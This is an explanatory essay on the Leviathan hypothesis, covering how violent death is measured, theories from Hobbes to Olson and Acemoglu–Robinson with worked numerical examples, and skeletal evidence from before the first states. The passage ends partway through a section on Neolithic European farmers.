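# Has growing collective power made people safer from violence, and when has it failed to?

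## The claim and how violent death is measured

The Leviathan hypothesis is the claim that a state able to punish private violence lowers the rate at which people die by violence. The name comes from *Leviathan* (1651), in which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people with no common power above them live in continual fear of a violent death, and that a ruler able to punish aggressors can free them from that fear. Hobbes knew almost nothing about how people without governments lived. Since then, archaeologists have examined thousands of skeletons for wounds, anthropologists have recorded deaths in societies outside any state's control, and historians have counted murders in court records, so the claim can now be tested, at least roughly.

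Until about 10,000 years ago, everyone lived by hunting and gathering. The first states appeared around 5,000 years ago, and today almost everyone lives in one.

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the claim its best-known modern form in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), where he called a state that protects its citizens from one another perhaps the most consistent reducer of violence in his survey. By his figures, violent death fell fivefold when the first states took control of bands, tribes and chiefdoms, and homicide fell another thirtyfold when the fiefs of Europe later merged into kingdoms with working law enforcement. These figures can't be multiplied into a 150-fold gain in safety, because the first covers violent death of every kind, including raids and battles, while the second covers only murder and leaves out deaths in the wars those kingdoms fought.

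The obvious objection to that omission is that governments that stamped out feuding also acquired the means to conscript, bomb, deport and starve people on a scale no chieftain could manage. Cold Takes' *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities*, a blog essay, estimates that the two world wars and the regimes of Stalin and Mao killed about 50 people per 100,000 per year, averaged over the entire twentieth century. That is close to the worst national murder rates of today, and enough to cancel the long fall in European homicide. The essay criticises Pinker for charting murder over the centuries but never murder, war and atrocity combined. Pinker's answer is that even the whole century's organised killing, at roughly 60 per 100,000 per year, falls far below his average for peoples without states.

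### Three questions that often run together

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether the risk of violent death fell, whether states caused the fall, and whether it mattered how people shared power inside the state.

Counting deaths can show whether the risk of violent death fell, but not why. Pinker credits the state and four other forces (commerce, the growing influence of women, wider sympathies, and the spread of reasoning), so even on his account governments did not produce all of the difference between a Neolithic village and modern Denmark. A state can also reduce one kind of killing without lowering the overall risk of violent death, if it sharply reduces feuding among its subjects but loses as many of them in its wars as it saved.

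An average over all states ignores differences in how people share power, combining governments that rarely kill their citizens with governments that have killed them by the million. Pinker concedes that a ruler who punishes people indiscriminately to stay in power can do as much harm as he prevents. In *A 2022 Update on Rates of Prestate Violence*, Pinker (2022) calls liberal democracy the "least bad system" because it is strong enough to keep citizens from killing each other and does not kill them itself. This claim is much narrower than the claim that states make people safe, and it is the version most worth testing.

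It also requires distinguishing two senses of power. The sociologist Talcott Parsons, in a 1960 essay that the encyclopedia entry *collective and distributive power* summarises, distinguished the power that A and B have together from the power that A has over B. Domhoff, in *Basics of Studying Power*, describes collective power as a group's capacity to realise its common goals, which it owes to organisation, cooperation, morale and technology. Collective power in this sense is what a society can do when its members act together, whoever directs it. Concentration of power is the degree to which one person or a small group decides how to use it. One can rise without the other. A large democracy has enormous collective power, but its courts and legislature can stop its leader from acting alone. Works in Progress' *The prehistoric psychopath* retells the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account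 of Moawa, a village chief among the Yanomami of the Amazon, who had personally murdered at least 22 people and whose own villagers lived in mortal fear of him. Moawa commanded very little collective power, but hardly anyone could check how he used it.

In *Politics as a Vocation*, Max Weber gave the standard definition of a state as a community that successfully claims to be the only rightful user of force throughout its territory. Under this monopoly, other people and institutions may use force only as far as the state allows. A country with many murders can therefore still have a state, provided the murderers act outside the law and the government can usually enforce it. By the same reasoning, when a militia kills with a government's approval, those deaths should be attributed to the government even if no soldier took part.

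Mass killing is the deliberate killing of large numbers of non-combatants, though researchers use different thresholds for "large". The definition depends on the intention and the victims, so a rebel army can commit a mass killing just as a government can, but a battle between two armies is not a mass killing, however many soldiers die.

### Stateless does not mean hunter-gatherer

Stateless societies include farmers as well as hunter-gatherers, and readers of this literature often confuse "stateless" with "hunter-gatherer", which changes the answer. For some five thousand years between the first farms and the first states, farmers lived in villages, tribes and chiefdoms, with no government able to stop neighbours from fighting. Many still lived this way after states appeared elsewhere, including the gardening peoples of New Guinea and Amazonia and, into the twentieth century, the Montenegrin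 tribes in Europe. Some hunter-gatherers also settled down, such as the peoples of the Pacific Northwest, who lived in fixed and fairly wealthy communities beside rivers full of fish. For these reasons Pinker bases his comparison on the appearance of the state rather than the start of farming. He also warns against plotting violence by calendar date, since societies acquired states at different times and some later lost them.

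Thomson and Halstead (2023), in *How violent was the pre-agricultural world?*, show that the size of the decline in violent death depends heavily on the baseline. In the eight foraging societies they consider the best available guide to life before farming, the median was 124 violent deaths per 100,000 people per year. Among small-scale stateless farmers, it was 595. Their rough figure for the twentieth century, including the world wars, is 75. The foragers' rate was therefore about 1.7 times the twentieth-century rate, and the farmers' was about eight times.

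The right baseline depends on the question. Foragers are the better baseline for asking whether humans are violent by nature, because our species spent most of its existence foraging. Farmers are better for judging the effect of states, since the first states grew up among farming peoples. But the same figures suggest that farming raised the risk of violent death and states later lowered it. If so, part of the fall that Pinker credits to the state only undid an earlier rise. All of these numbers are shaky, as Thomson and Halstead say repeatedly, and eight societies (three of them from northern Australia) are a small sample.

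### Two measures and how to convert them

Researchers report violent death in two ways. The violent death rate is the number of violent deaths per 100,000 people per year. The share of deaths from violence is the percentage of all deaths that are violent. A police force or an anthropologist with a census can calculate the rate. Archaeologists studying a cemetery can usually calculate only the share, because they can count the skeletons with fatal wounds but seldom know how many people were alive at the time.

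To get from the share to the rate one needs the overall death rate, meaning the fraction of the population that dies each year from any cause:

violent death rate = share of deaths from violence × overall death rate

Multiplying the share of deaths that are violent by the overall death rate gives violent deaths divided by population, because the total number of deaths cancels out. Suppose 15% of deaths are violent in two societies. If 3% of people die each year in the first, its violent death rate is 0.15 × 0.03 = 0.0045, or 450 per 100,000. If only 1% die each year in the second, its rate is 150 per 100,000. A person in the first society is therefore three times as likely to die by violence in a given year, even though the share of violent deaths is the same.

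Those two death rates are realistic. Thomson and Halstead take 3,001 deaths per 100,000 per year, about 3%, as typical of hunter-gatherers, based on the median of five modern foraging societies. For the world in 2007, Our World in Data's *Data review* (2013) used 8 deaths per 1,000, or 0.8%. Because modern people die of other causes at a much lower rate, each violent death makes up a larger share of all deaths, so comparing shares understates any fall in the yearly risk. Pinker, for example, puts the violent share at 15% for prehistoric skeletons and 3% for the twentieth century, a fivefold difference. At 3% yearly mortality, the share for the skeletons converts to 450 violent deaths per 100,000 per year, which is seven and a half times his figure of 60 for the twentieth century.

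The conversion can also expose bad data. One widely used table attributes 21% of deaths among the Murngin of northern Australia to warfare, while other sources report about 330 violent deaths per 100,000 Murngin per year. Thomson and Halstead noticed that both figures can be true only if fewer than 1.6% of the Murngin died each year. That implies a life expectancy of about 63, which is hardly credible for foragers who fought so much, so they used 11% instead. The conversion is weaker for prehistoric populations because nobody knows their overall death rates. Every rate of violent death derived from old bones therefore relies on an overall death rate taken from modern foragers. Thomson and Halstead apply the same figure to early farmers because they have nothing better, though they call this problematic.

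They prefer the rate, which is better for comparing dangers across eras. The share is still useful because it approximates a person's lifetime odds of dying by violence. Someone who lives to 100 at a low yearly risk may face the same lifetime odds as someone who lives to 30 at a high one.

Neither measure counts attacks that the victim survived. Thomson and Halstead cite a 2002 study by Anthony Harris and colleagues, which estimated that the United States would have had 45,000 to 70,000 homicides a year in the late 1990s, instead of 15,000 to 20,000, if medicine had not improved since 1960. Part of any fall in violent death is therefore due to better medicine, which made people safer from being killed but is not evidence that they attacked each other less.

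### What goes into the count

Before anyone can add up violent deaths, they have to decide which deaths are violent, and the historical totals depend heavily on the decision.

Whether to count famine deaths is the largest of these choices. When officials seize grain or keep exporting it while people starve, some researchers count the dead as victims of violence and others do not. In the Cold Takes table of wars and atrocities, famines in British India account for 34% of the eighteenth century's toll. Without them, it falls from 33.3 deaths per 100,000 people per year to about 22. Deaths in slavery can matter even more for a single century. The Middle Eastern slave trade accounts for 95% of the eleventh century's toll of 3.5, which falls to about 0.2 without it.

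Disease in wartime raises a similar problem, because armies spread infection and wreck food supplies, and in many wars the resulting disease and hunger kill more people than wounds do. The datasets that Pinker used list about 40 million battle deaths in the twentieth century, about 0.7% of all deaths in that period. He allows that deaths from hunger and disease might triple or quadruple the number. Including genocides, purges and famines caused by policy brings the total to about 180 million, or 3%. That total still omits ordinary murder, for which no worldwide count exists. Thomson and Halstead's figure of 75 per 100,000 adds an educated guess for murder to Pinker's 60.

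A rate of violent death also depends on whose deaths are counted and against what population. Pinker gives the United States 3.7 war deaths per 100,000 per year over the twentieth century. This figure divides American war deaths by the American population, so it measures the risk to Americans. It excludes people whom American forces killed in Japan or Vietnam, so it cannot show whether powerful states make people in general safer. Errors in the denominator can also go unnoticed. Pinker's chart attributes 10% of deaths among the Tiwi of northern Australia to warfare, but Our World in Data traced the number to an estimate for men only and replaced it with 5.75% for the whole population.

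Estimates of violent death among the Hiwi, foragers of Venezuela and Colombia, depend heavily on whether killings by outsiders are counted. Our World in Data reports that of 153 recorded Hiwi deaths from before settled contact with outsiders, 11 (7.2%) were killings by other Hiwi. Violent deaths of all kinds made up 28%, and most of the difference was people killed by Venezuelans. At the typical forager death rate of 3% a year, these shares convert to about 215 and 840 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year. (The Hiwi probably died at a higher rate, which would raise both figures without changing the ratio between them.) Pinker's figure for the twentieth century is 60, so the Hiwi rate was about three and a half times as high counting only killings by other Hiwi, or fourteen times as high counting all violent deaths.

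The higher number correctly measures the danger a Hiwi faced, but it is a badly misleading measure of what happens when people live without a state, since most of the killers came from a society that had one. The same problem arises with the Ache of Paraguay. Pinker's chart attributes 30% of Ache deaths to warfare, but Thomson and Halstead report that the original study lists all 46 deaths behind that figure as people shot by Paraguayans.

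## Theories of why a powerful ruler protects or kills

A government that punishes murder among its own citizens may still kill people itself, or do little when its citizens kill outsiders, as Venezuelans killed the Hiwi. A theory of the state therefore has to explain why rulers protect anyone, and when they stop. Hobbes gave the classic answer, and most later theorists were replying to him.

### Hobbes's three causes of quarrel

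In the *Leviathan* chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, Hobbes argued that people are equal enough that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by trickery or by teaming up with others, so nobody is safe. He named three causes of quarrel. Competition leads people to attack for gain. Diffidence, by which he meant distrust, leads them to attack for safety, because someone who expects an attack does better to strike first. Glory leads them to attack for reputation, over trifles such as a word or a smile.

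This argument depends mainly on distrust. A man who is content with what he has must still worry that his neighbour isn't, and the neighbour has the same worry about him. Hobbes thought that even moderate people would have to conquer others to survive, since a few men enjoy conquest and would soon become stronger than anyone who only defended himself.

Hobbes never believed that the whole world had lived in this state of war at once. To support his account, he cited the peoples of America, how people behave in civil wars, and his readers' habit of locking their doors at night even though they had laws and officers to protect them. He defined war as a known readiness to fight over a stretch of time, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days. By that definition, a society with few killings can still be at war, so violent death rates test only part of his claim.

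Hobbes argued that promises can't remove the distrust, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Small alliances don't help much, since a few extra men can give the other side enough of an advantage to encourage an attack. A large crowd may unite against a foreign enemy, but its members will fight each other once the enemy has gone. His remedy was for everyone to hand over their strength to one man or one assembly, who could then frighten them all into keeping the peace.

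Hobbes saw that kings have no such power above them, and described them as standing like gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other. He thought this standoff did ordinary people little harm, because the same weapons protected their work and trade. But the Thirty Years' War, which had ended three years before he published, had killed millions of people in central Europe and was strong evidence against this view.

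### A worked game

Pinker restates the argument about distrust as a game he calls the Pacifist's Dilemma, in which two neighbours each choose whether to keep the peace or attack. The payoffs below are for one neighbour, Ann. The numbers are arbitrary, but their order is plausible, and a victim loses far more than an attacker gains.

| | Neighbour keeps the peace | Neighbour attacks |
|---|---|---|
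| Ann keeps the peace | 5 | −100 |
| Ann attacks | 10 | −50 |

Suppose Ann and her neighbour must each choose whether to attack or keep the peace. If her neighbour keeps the peace, Ann gains 10 by attacking and 5 by keeping the peace too. If her neighbour attacks, she loses 50 by attacking too and 100 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for her in both cases, and the same is true for her neighbour. So both attack and each loses 50, although each would have gained 5 if both had kept the peace.

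Now suppose a ruler fines every attacker an amount F. Against a peaceful neighbour, attacking yields 10 − F and peace yields 5, so peace is the better choice if the fine is above 5. Mutual peace is then stable, because neither neighbour gains by breaking it. Against a neighbour who attacks, attacking yields −50 − F and peace yields −100, so the fine must be above 50 to make peace the better choice whatever the neighbour does.

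With a fine between 5 and 50, mutual peace and mutual attack are both stable, and Ann's choice depends on how far she trusts her neighbour. Let p be the probability, in her judgement, that the neighbour will keep the peace. Her expected payoffs are:

peace: 5p − 100(1 − p)

attack: (10 − F)p + (−50 − F)(1 − p)

Peace is better when p is greater than (50 − F)/45. Pinker suggests a penalty of three times the advantage gained by attacking, which here is a fine of 15. With that fine, Ann should keep the peace only if she is more than 78% sure that her neighbour will. With a fine of 40, anything above 22% is enough. A moderately effective state could therefore have peace in one valley and feuds in the next under the same laws, because people expect different things of their neighbours.

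F is an attacker's expected fine, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A ruler who catches one attacker in ten has to impose a penalty of 500 to produce an expected fine of 50. This is one reason the Leviathan hypothesis depends so much on state capacity, meaning a government's ability to gather information, enforce orders, tax and fight.

It also matters whom the ruler punishes. If he takes the same amount from everyone, peaceful or not, every number in the table falls equally and attacking is still the better choice. Even a ruler who stops all the fighting can cancel the benefit by taking 55 from each person, which leaves them with 5 − 55 = −50, the same as when they fought each other.

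### Locke's objection

The game leaves out the ruler's own interests, and Hobbes's critics focused on that omission. Hobbes had expected this criticism and replied that the worst any government normally does to its people is hardly noticeable beside the miseries of a civil war. He added that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, since a king can't be rich or secure if his people are poor or too weak to fight.

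Hobbes argued that because subjects have authorised whatever the ruler does, a ruler who puts an innocent subject to death sins against God but does not wrong the subject. He did allow people to resist anyone who comes to kill them, and he held that the duty to obey lasts only as long as the ruler can protect them. But he opposed dividing the ruler's power. In his view, England had fallen into civil war because people came to believe that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared that power.

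John Locke, whose main political work came out in 1689, thought it would be a very odd bargain for people who feared each other to put everyone under the law except one man and then give that man all their weapons. He compared this to taking care to avoid harm from polecats and foxes but thinking it safe to be eaten by lions.

Locke argued that someone exposed to the whims of one ruler who commands 100,000 men is in more danger than someone exposed to those of 100,000 separate men. A person can resist separate men on fairly equal terms, but not an army. This weakens Hobbes's starting point, that people are equal enough to be dangerous to one another, because that rough equality disappears once one person directs the collective power of all the others.

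Locke also denied that peace among subjects showed any goodwill in the ruler. He compared such a ruler to an owner who stops his working animals from hurting each other because they work for him. He thought safety required standing laws that bound the rulers too, made by an assembly whose members would afterwards go home and live under them. He wanted different people to enforce the laws, because anyone who both made and enforced them would be tempted to exempt himself.

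Hobbes and Locke disagreed partly about facts. Hobbes thought that limiting a ruler's power leads to civil war, which kills more people than the ruler would have, while Locke thought a ruler without limits was the greater danger. The political scientist Rudolph Rummel later turned Locke's worry into a statistical claim that the more power a government has, the more people it kills.

### Disarming the lords

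Hobbes and Locke reasoned from an imagined agreement, whereas the sociologist Charles Tilly, in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), started from what European kings did. Five hundred years ago, great lords, pirates and bandits had armed men of their own, and kings often hired them. No king could fight a war without the lords' private armies, which could also turn against him.

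In England, the Tudors broke up the lords' armed bands and razed their fortresses. They also discouraged lords from settling disputes by force, and tenants from helping them. In France, Cardinal Richelieu, chief minister to Louis XIII, began a similar campaign in the 1620s by destroying the castles of rebel lords and condemning duels and private armies. The French state took another half-century to gain a real monopoly on force.

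Tilly compared the result to a protection racket. He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges people to reduce it. Governments do much the same when they provoke the wars from which they offer protection, or when their own tax collectors and soldiers are the biggest danger their subjects face. In an example Tilly took from the economic historian Frederic Lane, a prince collects 75 units in taxes, spends 50 on holding off enemies and keeping order, and keeps the other 25 as tribute. Lane expected a citizen-controlled government to hold down both the cost of protection and the tribute. A monarch would push the tribute as high as he could, and a military junta would do the same while also raising its own wages.

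On this view, kings pacified their territories for their own benefit, and any safety their subjects gained was largely a by-product. Subjects had some leverage because kings needed men, food and money from them to fight wars. When ordinary people resisted strongly enough, kings conceded rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies, which limited what later kings could do. Many twentieth-century governments built powerful armies without having to make such concessions, because foreign patrons gave them weapons and training.

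Tilly acknowledged that his essay contained few illustrations and no evidence "worthy of the name". It is a good account of how a government might come to depend on its subjects, but we can't use it to estimate how many lives that dependence saved.

The German sociologist Norbert Elias had already described some of the same history in *The Civilizing Process* (1939), but he was more interested in how it changed people's characters. A knight with his own castle could lose his temper at little risk to himself. Once the king had a monopoly on force, an ambitious nobleman had to compete for favour at court, where an outburst could ruin him and people who watched others closely and controlled themselves did well. Other classes copied the manners of the court.

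Trade also discouraged violence, according to Pinker's summary of Elias's theory. Growing kingdoms supplied money and enforced contracts, which made commerce more attractive, and merchants, craftsmen and officials gradually displaced warriors. People came to depend on many more strangers and had more to lose by offending them. Elias argued that, over several generations, the fear of outside punishment became a habit of self-restraint. Historians have since tested his theory against European court records.

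Elias gives a good reason to expect fewer stabbings in taverns, but much less reason to expect fewer massacres, because an official with self-control can carry out an order to kill without anger.

### Olson's stationary bandit

Locke's remark about the owner and his working animals contains the core of a theory that the economist Mancur Olson worked out three centuries later in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson had been reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords held much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson wondered why people would prefer a warlord who stayed and kept taxing them to bandits who robbed them and left.

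In Olson's theory, a roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because the next bandit will get whatever he leaves behind. People then stop producing things that bandits can steal. A stationary bandit, who has a monopoly on theft in one territory, does better by taking a regular share, so that people still have a reason to work. He also has a reason to stop others from robbing, maiming or murdering his subjects, because they pay him taxes. Olson likened him to a rancher who guards and waters his cattle, and the roving bandit to a wolf.

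The ruler still acts in his own interest. He raises taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy enough to reduce his revenue. If that happens at a tax rate of one third, he receives a third of any growth in his subjects' income, so he will keep spending on order and other public services as long as each extra dollar spent raises their income by at least three dollars. His subjects would benefit from more spending, but they are still much better off than under roving bandits.

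This depends on how long the ruler expects to stay. A ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any property worth more than a year's tax on it. Olson wrote that a ruler with no reason to care about the future at all turns back into a roving bandit. Insecure borders have a similar effect, because a ruler who may soon lose a province has little reason to look after it.

Olson was writing about property, but the same reasoning extends to lives. Let t be the tax a subject pays each year, N the number of years the ruler expects to go on collecting it, and g what the ruler gains by killing him, perhaps by taking his land or removing a possible rebel. Leaving out interest, and any revenge by the victim's relatives, killing pays when

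g > t × N

Suppose a ruler collects 10 a year in tax from a subject and would gain 50 by killing him. If the ruler expects another 20 years in power, he spares the subject, because killing him would lose 200 in taxes. If the ruler expects only 3 more years, he kills the subject, because he would lose only 30.

Long horizons offer no protection to people who are easy to replace. If settlers can take over the dead man's farm and pay the same tax after two years, the ruler loses only 20, even if he expects to rule for decades. Subjects are also in danger when the ruler's income needs few workers. If he lives off oil, diamonds or foreign aid, t is close to zero for most of the population, and even a small gain is enough to make killing them worthwhile. (Machines that could replace workers and soldiers would have the same effect, which is why this argument comes up in forecasts about AI.)

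Olson also argued that hunter-gatherers had no economic reason to keep captives, because a captive forager produces too little beyond his own food to be worth guarding. Conquered farmers were worth exploiting, which gave their conquerors a reason to let them live. Olson cites a survey of ethnographic accounts that found almost no slaves in the simplest societies but many in more advanced agricultural ones.

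He also disagreed with Hobbes about small groups. In a band of 50 to 100 people, each family gets a noticeable share of the benefits of peace, so the families can often keep order by agreement. In a society of a million, a person who helps keep public order bears the full burden of his effort but gets about a millionth of the benefit. Thomson and Halstead found a lower rate of violent death among foragers than among stateless farmers, which fits this argument. The support is weak, though, because their figures include killings between groups and Olson's argument covers only peace within them.

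### Rulers who want something other than revenue

Stalin and Mao each ruled for about a quarter of a century, and each presided over millions of deaths among the people whose work supported him. The economist Tyler Cowen's blog post *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) uses them as the main objection to Olson's argument, which assumes that the stationary bandit is something like a profit-maximiser.

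Olson knew that autocrats want more than income. He listed military power, international prestige and larger territories among their expensive tastes, and he credited Stalin with finding a way to extract a larger share of output than any earlier regime. But a ruler still needs a productive population to satisfy those tastes. The harder case is a ruler who values the deaths themselves, because he thinks a class or a people stands in the way of a better society. For him, g in the inequality above can be as large as he likes, and no realistic loss of tax will restrain him. A defender of Olson could explain any massacre this way afterward, so the theory is testable only if someone can establish beforehand what the ruler wanted.

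Some statistical evidence also suggests that time in office doesn't make leaders gentler. Gary Uzonyi's *Leader Tenure, Genocide, and Politicide During Civil War* (2022) examined every genocide and politicide (the mass killing of people for their political position) during civil wars since 1946, and found that longer-serving leaders were more likely to commit them. Uzonyi argues that rebels know a long-serving leader well and doubt that he will keep to concessions, so the leader has less to offer them in negotiations and is more tempted to destroy them and their supporters.

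This fits poorly with Olson's argument but doesn't directly refute it, because Uzonyi measured how long leaders had already ruled, while Olson's argument is about how long they expect to keep ruling. A dictator who has ruled for twenty years may still expect to lose power very soon if rebels are outside the capital.

### When a ruler fears his subjects

Civil war also brings back Hobbes's problem of distrust, now between the ruler and his people. *Violent Repression as a Commitment Problem*, a study of killings by authoritarian governments, presents a formal model of how this can happen. A shock such as a food shortage hits a country with large cities, where people can gather quickly and threaten the regime. Civilians might be willing to promise not to rise up, but they can't bind themselves to that promise, so the regime kills first. The study found support for the model in data on all authoritarian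 states between 1996 and 2008.

Suppose a ruler would lose 100 if he were overthrown, and would lose 20 in taxes and workers from a campaign of killing that removed any chance of revolt. He is better off killing once the chance of revolt rises above 20%. If a bad harvest raises it from 5% to 30%, he kills people he left alone the year before, even though he is no crueller and they may have had no plans to rebel.

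Now suppose he could lose office but stay safe and keep his property, so that losing power would leave him only 15 worse off. The killing would still leave him 20 worse off, so he would never gain by it, even if he were certain to fall without it. Elections and courts might therefore save lives by making defeat bearable for the ruler, as well as by limiting what he can do in office.

In *Rulers as Mass Murderers* (2006), Scott Gates and Aysegul Aydin criticised earlier researchers for placing every country on a single scale from autocracy to democracy. They later separated three features of political institutions: how widely people take part in politics, how leaders come to power, and what limits leaders face once in power. *From Repression to Genocide* (Gates and Aydin 2008) reports that limits on the leader were particularly effective at reducing mass killing, but that mass participation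 without such limits made it more likely. One possible reason is that a majority has a stake in its own income and safety but may have very little stake in those of a minority.

Their 2008 paper adds a formal theory of how repression turns into mass murder. In this theory, a leader first takes rights away from a group and represses it for some time. Each step raises the risk of the next, and mass murder may come at the end. If this is right, outsiders should get some warning. In the food-shortage model, a sudden shock can be enough to lead to killing, so outsiders may get less warning.

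### A strong state and a strong society

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that a state and its subjects can grow stronger together, and that people are free from violence and domination only where this happens. Hobbes, by contrast, assumed that the state would lose any power its subjects gained.

*The Narrow Corridor* distinguishes three situations. Where the state is absent, people rely on custom and feuding, and they may use custom to stop anyone from becoming powerful enough to found a state. The Tiv of Nigeria, for instance, brought down ambitious men by accusing them of witchcraft. Where the state is strong and society is weak, the government can stop private violence, but nobody can hold the government in check. The corridor is the situation between these two, where organised citizens can sue, strike, protest and vote against a state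 that is still strong enough to control them.

A government and its citizens have to keep pace with each other. When a government learns to tax incomes or keep records on everyone, citizens need better courts, newspapers and associations to keep it in check. Citizens who trust those checks are more willing to pay the taxes and share the information. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Unlike Hobbes, they therefore expect limits on rulers to make a state more capable over time.

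Their account owes much to histories like Tilly's, in which rulers gave up some control in return for resources. Its weakness is that the strength of a society is hard to measure. If we call a society strong because its government behaves well, we can't then use that strength to explain the good behavior. A fair test needs an independent measure, such as whether courts have overruled the ruler.

### The break-even condition

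None of these theories can tell us by itself whether a given ruler saves more lives than he takes. That requires a comparison of two rates. Suppose private violence kills b people per 100,000 per year without a ruler and a people per 100,000 per year with one, so the ruler prevents b − a deaths. Suppose also that he or one of his successors kills a share k of the population once every T years. Averaged over time, this costs k/T a year. The ruler breaks even when

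b − a = k/T

Suppose having a ruler cuts private killing from 100 to 20 deaths per 100,000 people per year, which saves 80 lives. If a ruler kills 5% of the population, or 5,000 per 100,000, once every 200 years, that adds an average of 5,000/200 = 25 deaths a year. That still leaves 55 fewer deaths per 100,000 per year than there would be without a ruler. The gain disappears if killing on that scale happens once every 5,000/80 = 62.5 years.

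Deaths in the ruler's wars also have to be subtracted from the lives he saves. If his wars kill another 30 of his subjects per 100,000 per year, the net number of lives saved falls to 50 per 100,000 per year, and killing 5% of the population once a century is enough to cancel that.

The answer also depends heavily on the starting rate. Suppose b is Thomson and Halstead's median and the ruler brings all violence other than his own down to 20. He would cancel the gain by killing 5% of the population about every nine years if the starting rate were the stateless farmers' 595, or about every 48 years if it were the foragers' 124. Almost any state would be less violent than the stateless farmers, but a state could plausibly be more violent than the foragers.

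An average death rate does not show which groups the victims belong to. If a ruler kills 5% of the population and all the victims belong to a minority that makes up 10% of it, half of that minority dies. The majority could be much safer under the same ruler.

Rare disasters are also easy to miss. If a government has a 1 in 200 chance each year of starting such a massacre, someone who watched it for fifty years would have about a 78% chance of seeing none. At the break-even frequency of once in 62.5 years, that chance is still about 45%. A few peaceful decades in one country therefore reveal little about k/T, and researchers need to look at many countries or many centuries.

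### What the evidence should show if each theory is right

If Hobbes was right, violent deaths should fall when a state takes control of people who had no state, and rise again when it collapses. Olson would expect violence to fall most among large farming populations, and less within small bands that could already keep order by agreement. Tilly's account allows for a period of rising violence while rulers are still fighting their rivals and extracting resources from their new subjects to pay for the fighting.

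Police strikes can help show whether people keep the peace out of fear of punishment or out of habit. If they do so mainly because they expect to be fined, crime should jump within hours or days of the police leaving the streets. If Elias was right about self-restraint, most people should behave much as before, at least for a while. His theory also implies that murder fell over generations, and that the nobles who moved to court gave up violence before the classes that copied them.

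Comparing governments is the best way to test whether limits on rulers save lives. Hobbes would expect countries that divide power to have more civil wars and more deaths overall. Locke would expect unchecked rulers to kill more of their own subjects. Gates and Aydin's results suggest looking at courts and legislatures separately from elections, since voting alone may not protect minorities. Acemoglu and Robinson would expect the lowest death rates where the state is highly capable and the executive is tightly constrained. A capable state without those constraints should be good at preventing murder but dangerous in other ways.

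If rulers protect the people they depend on, they should be more willing to kill those whose labour they don't need, whose land they can give to others, or whose taxes they don't expect to be around to collect. Tilly's account implies that governments that get their weapons from abroad should also be more willing to kill. The strongest evidence against Olson would be secure rulers who expected to stay in power for decades and depended on their subjects' work, but still killed them on a large scale.

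## Skeletons from before and after the first states

Nobody recorded deaths in the villages that came before the first states, so skeletons are the only direct evidence of whether killing fell once those states took control. Archaeologists have examined enough skeletons, especially in the Middle East and the Andes, to compare people who lived in the same region before, during and after the rise of states. But they mostly count head injuries, and most of the injured people survived.

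### Reading an injury from bone

Living bone repairs itself, so a fracture with smooth edges or new bone growth shows that the person survived the blow. Injuries from around the time of death, called perimortem trauma, show no sign of healing. Fresh bone is moist and tends to break at a slant, leaving bevelled edges and cracks that radiate from the point of impact. Dry bone tends to snap at right angles, often leaving a surface of a different colour from the rest. These differences let archaeologists rule out damage that happened in the ground. An unhealed fracture shows that a blow landed close to the time of death, but it doesn't quite prove that the blow was fatal.

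Researchers use the location of injuries to help separate assaults from accidents. Falls usually injure the head below where a hat brim would sit, while an attacker's blows often land above it. A broken forearm can come from raising an arm to shield the head, and an arrowhead stuck in a bone is almost certainly from an attack. Fibiger, Ahlström and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* that any single injury might be an accident, but accidents are a poor explanation for hundreds of injuries in the same places on the skull.

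Many killings leave no mark on bone. Fibiger and her colleagues cite a study of nineteenth-century arrow wounds in which only a third of the arrows hit a bone, and they estimate that about half of all violent injuries to the body are invisible in Neolithic skeletons. Even in the mass grave of a massacred community at Talheim in Germany, some of the dead have no visible wounds. *Violence in fishing, hunting, and gathering societies of the Atacama Desert coast* (Standen, Santoro and colleagues, 2023) covers bodies from northern Chile, about a fifth of which still had some skin or other soft tissue. Some of these had soft-tissue wounds, in the abdomen for example, that had not touched the skeleton. A count of fatal wounds on bone is therefore a minimum count of killings, which is why Thomson and Halstead adjust skeletal estimates before using them.

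Healed injuries have a different problem, because they accumulate with age. If an adult has a 0.4% chance each year of a blow that leaves a scar on the skull, about 8% of people will have one after 20 years of adult life, and about 15% after 40. A population that lived longer could have twice as many healed injuries without being more violent.

### A prediction from other mammals

In 2016 the ecologist José María Gómez and his colleagues tried to predict the level of lethal violence in humans from the levels in related species. For *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, they collected causes of death for more than a thousand mammal species and calculated the share of deaths caused by members of the same species, which averaged about 0.3%. Because related species tend to have similar levels, they could use the mammal family tree to predict a share for humans, which was 2%. This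 was close to their estimate for the common ancestor of the primates and to the share they found in prehistoric bands and tribes. However, they found much higher shares in some later periods, including the Middle Ages, and much lower ones in modern states.

The 2% figure can't establish a natural level of human violence against which to judge the effect of states. Species as closely related as chimpanzees and bonobos differ a great deal in how often they kill, so ancestry leaves much of the variation unexplained. The mammal figures also include the killing of infants, which cemeteries rarely reveal. The human comparison mixes skeletons with written records. Most fatal wounds to soft tissue leave no mark on bone, and chroniclers took a special interest in battles, so part of the medieval rise may come from the change in sources.

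The 2% is also a share of deaths. At the typical forager death rate of 3% a year, it converts to 60 violent deaths per 100,000 people per year, the same as Pinker's figure for the twentieth century with both world wars included. The prediction therefore gives no strong reason to think that people before states faced a much higher yearly risk of violent death than people in the most destructive century of the state era.

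### Farmers in Neolithic Europe

Europe's first farmers had no states. Fibiger and colleagues combined studies of 2,363 of their skeletons from six countries. On average, 10.9% had a head injury and 3.2% had an unhealed one. The share with any head injury ranged from about 7.5% in France and Germany to 16.9% in Denmark. Northern Spain had many healed injuries (11.5%) but almost no lethal ones (0.5%), which suggests that people there fought often but seldom to the death.

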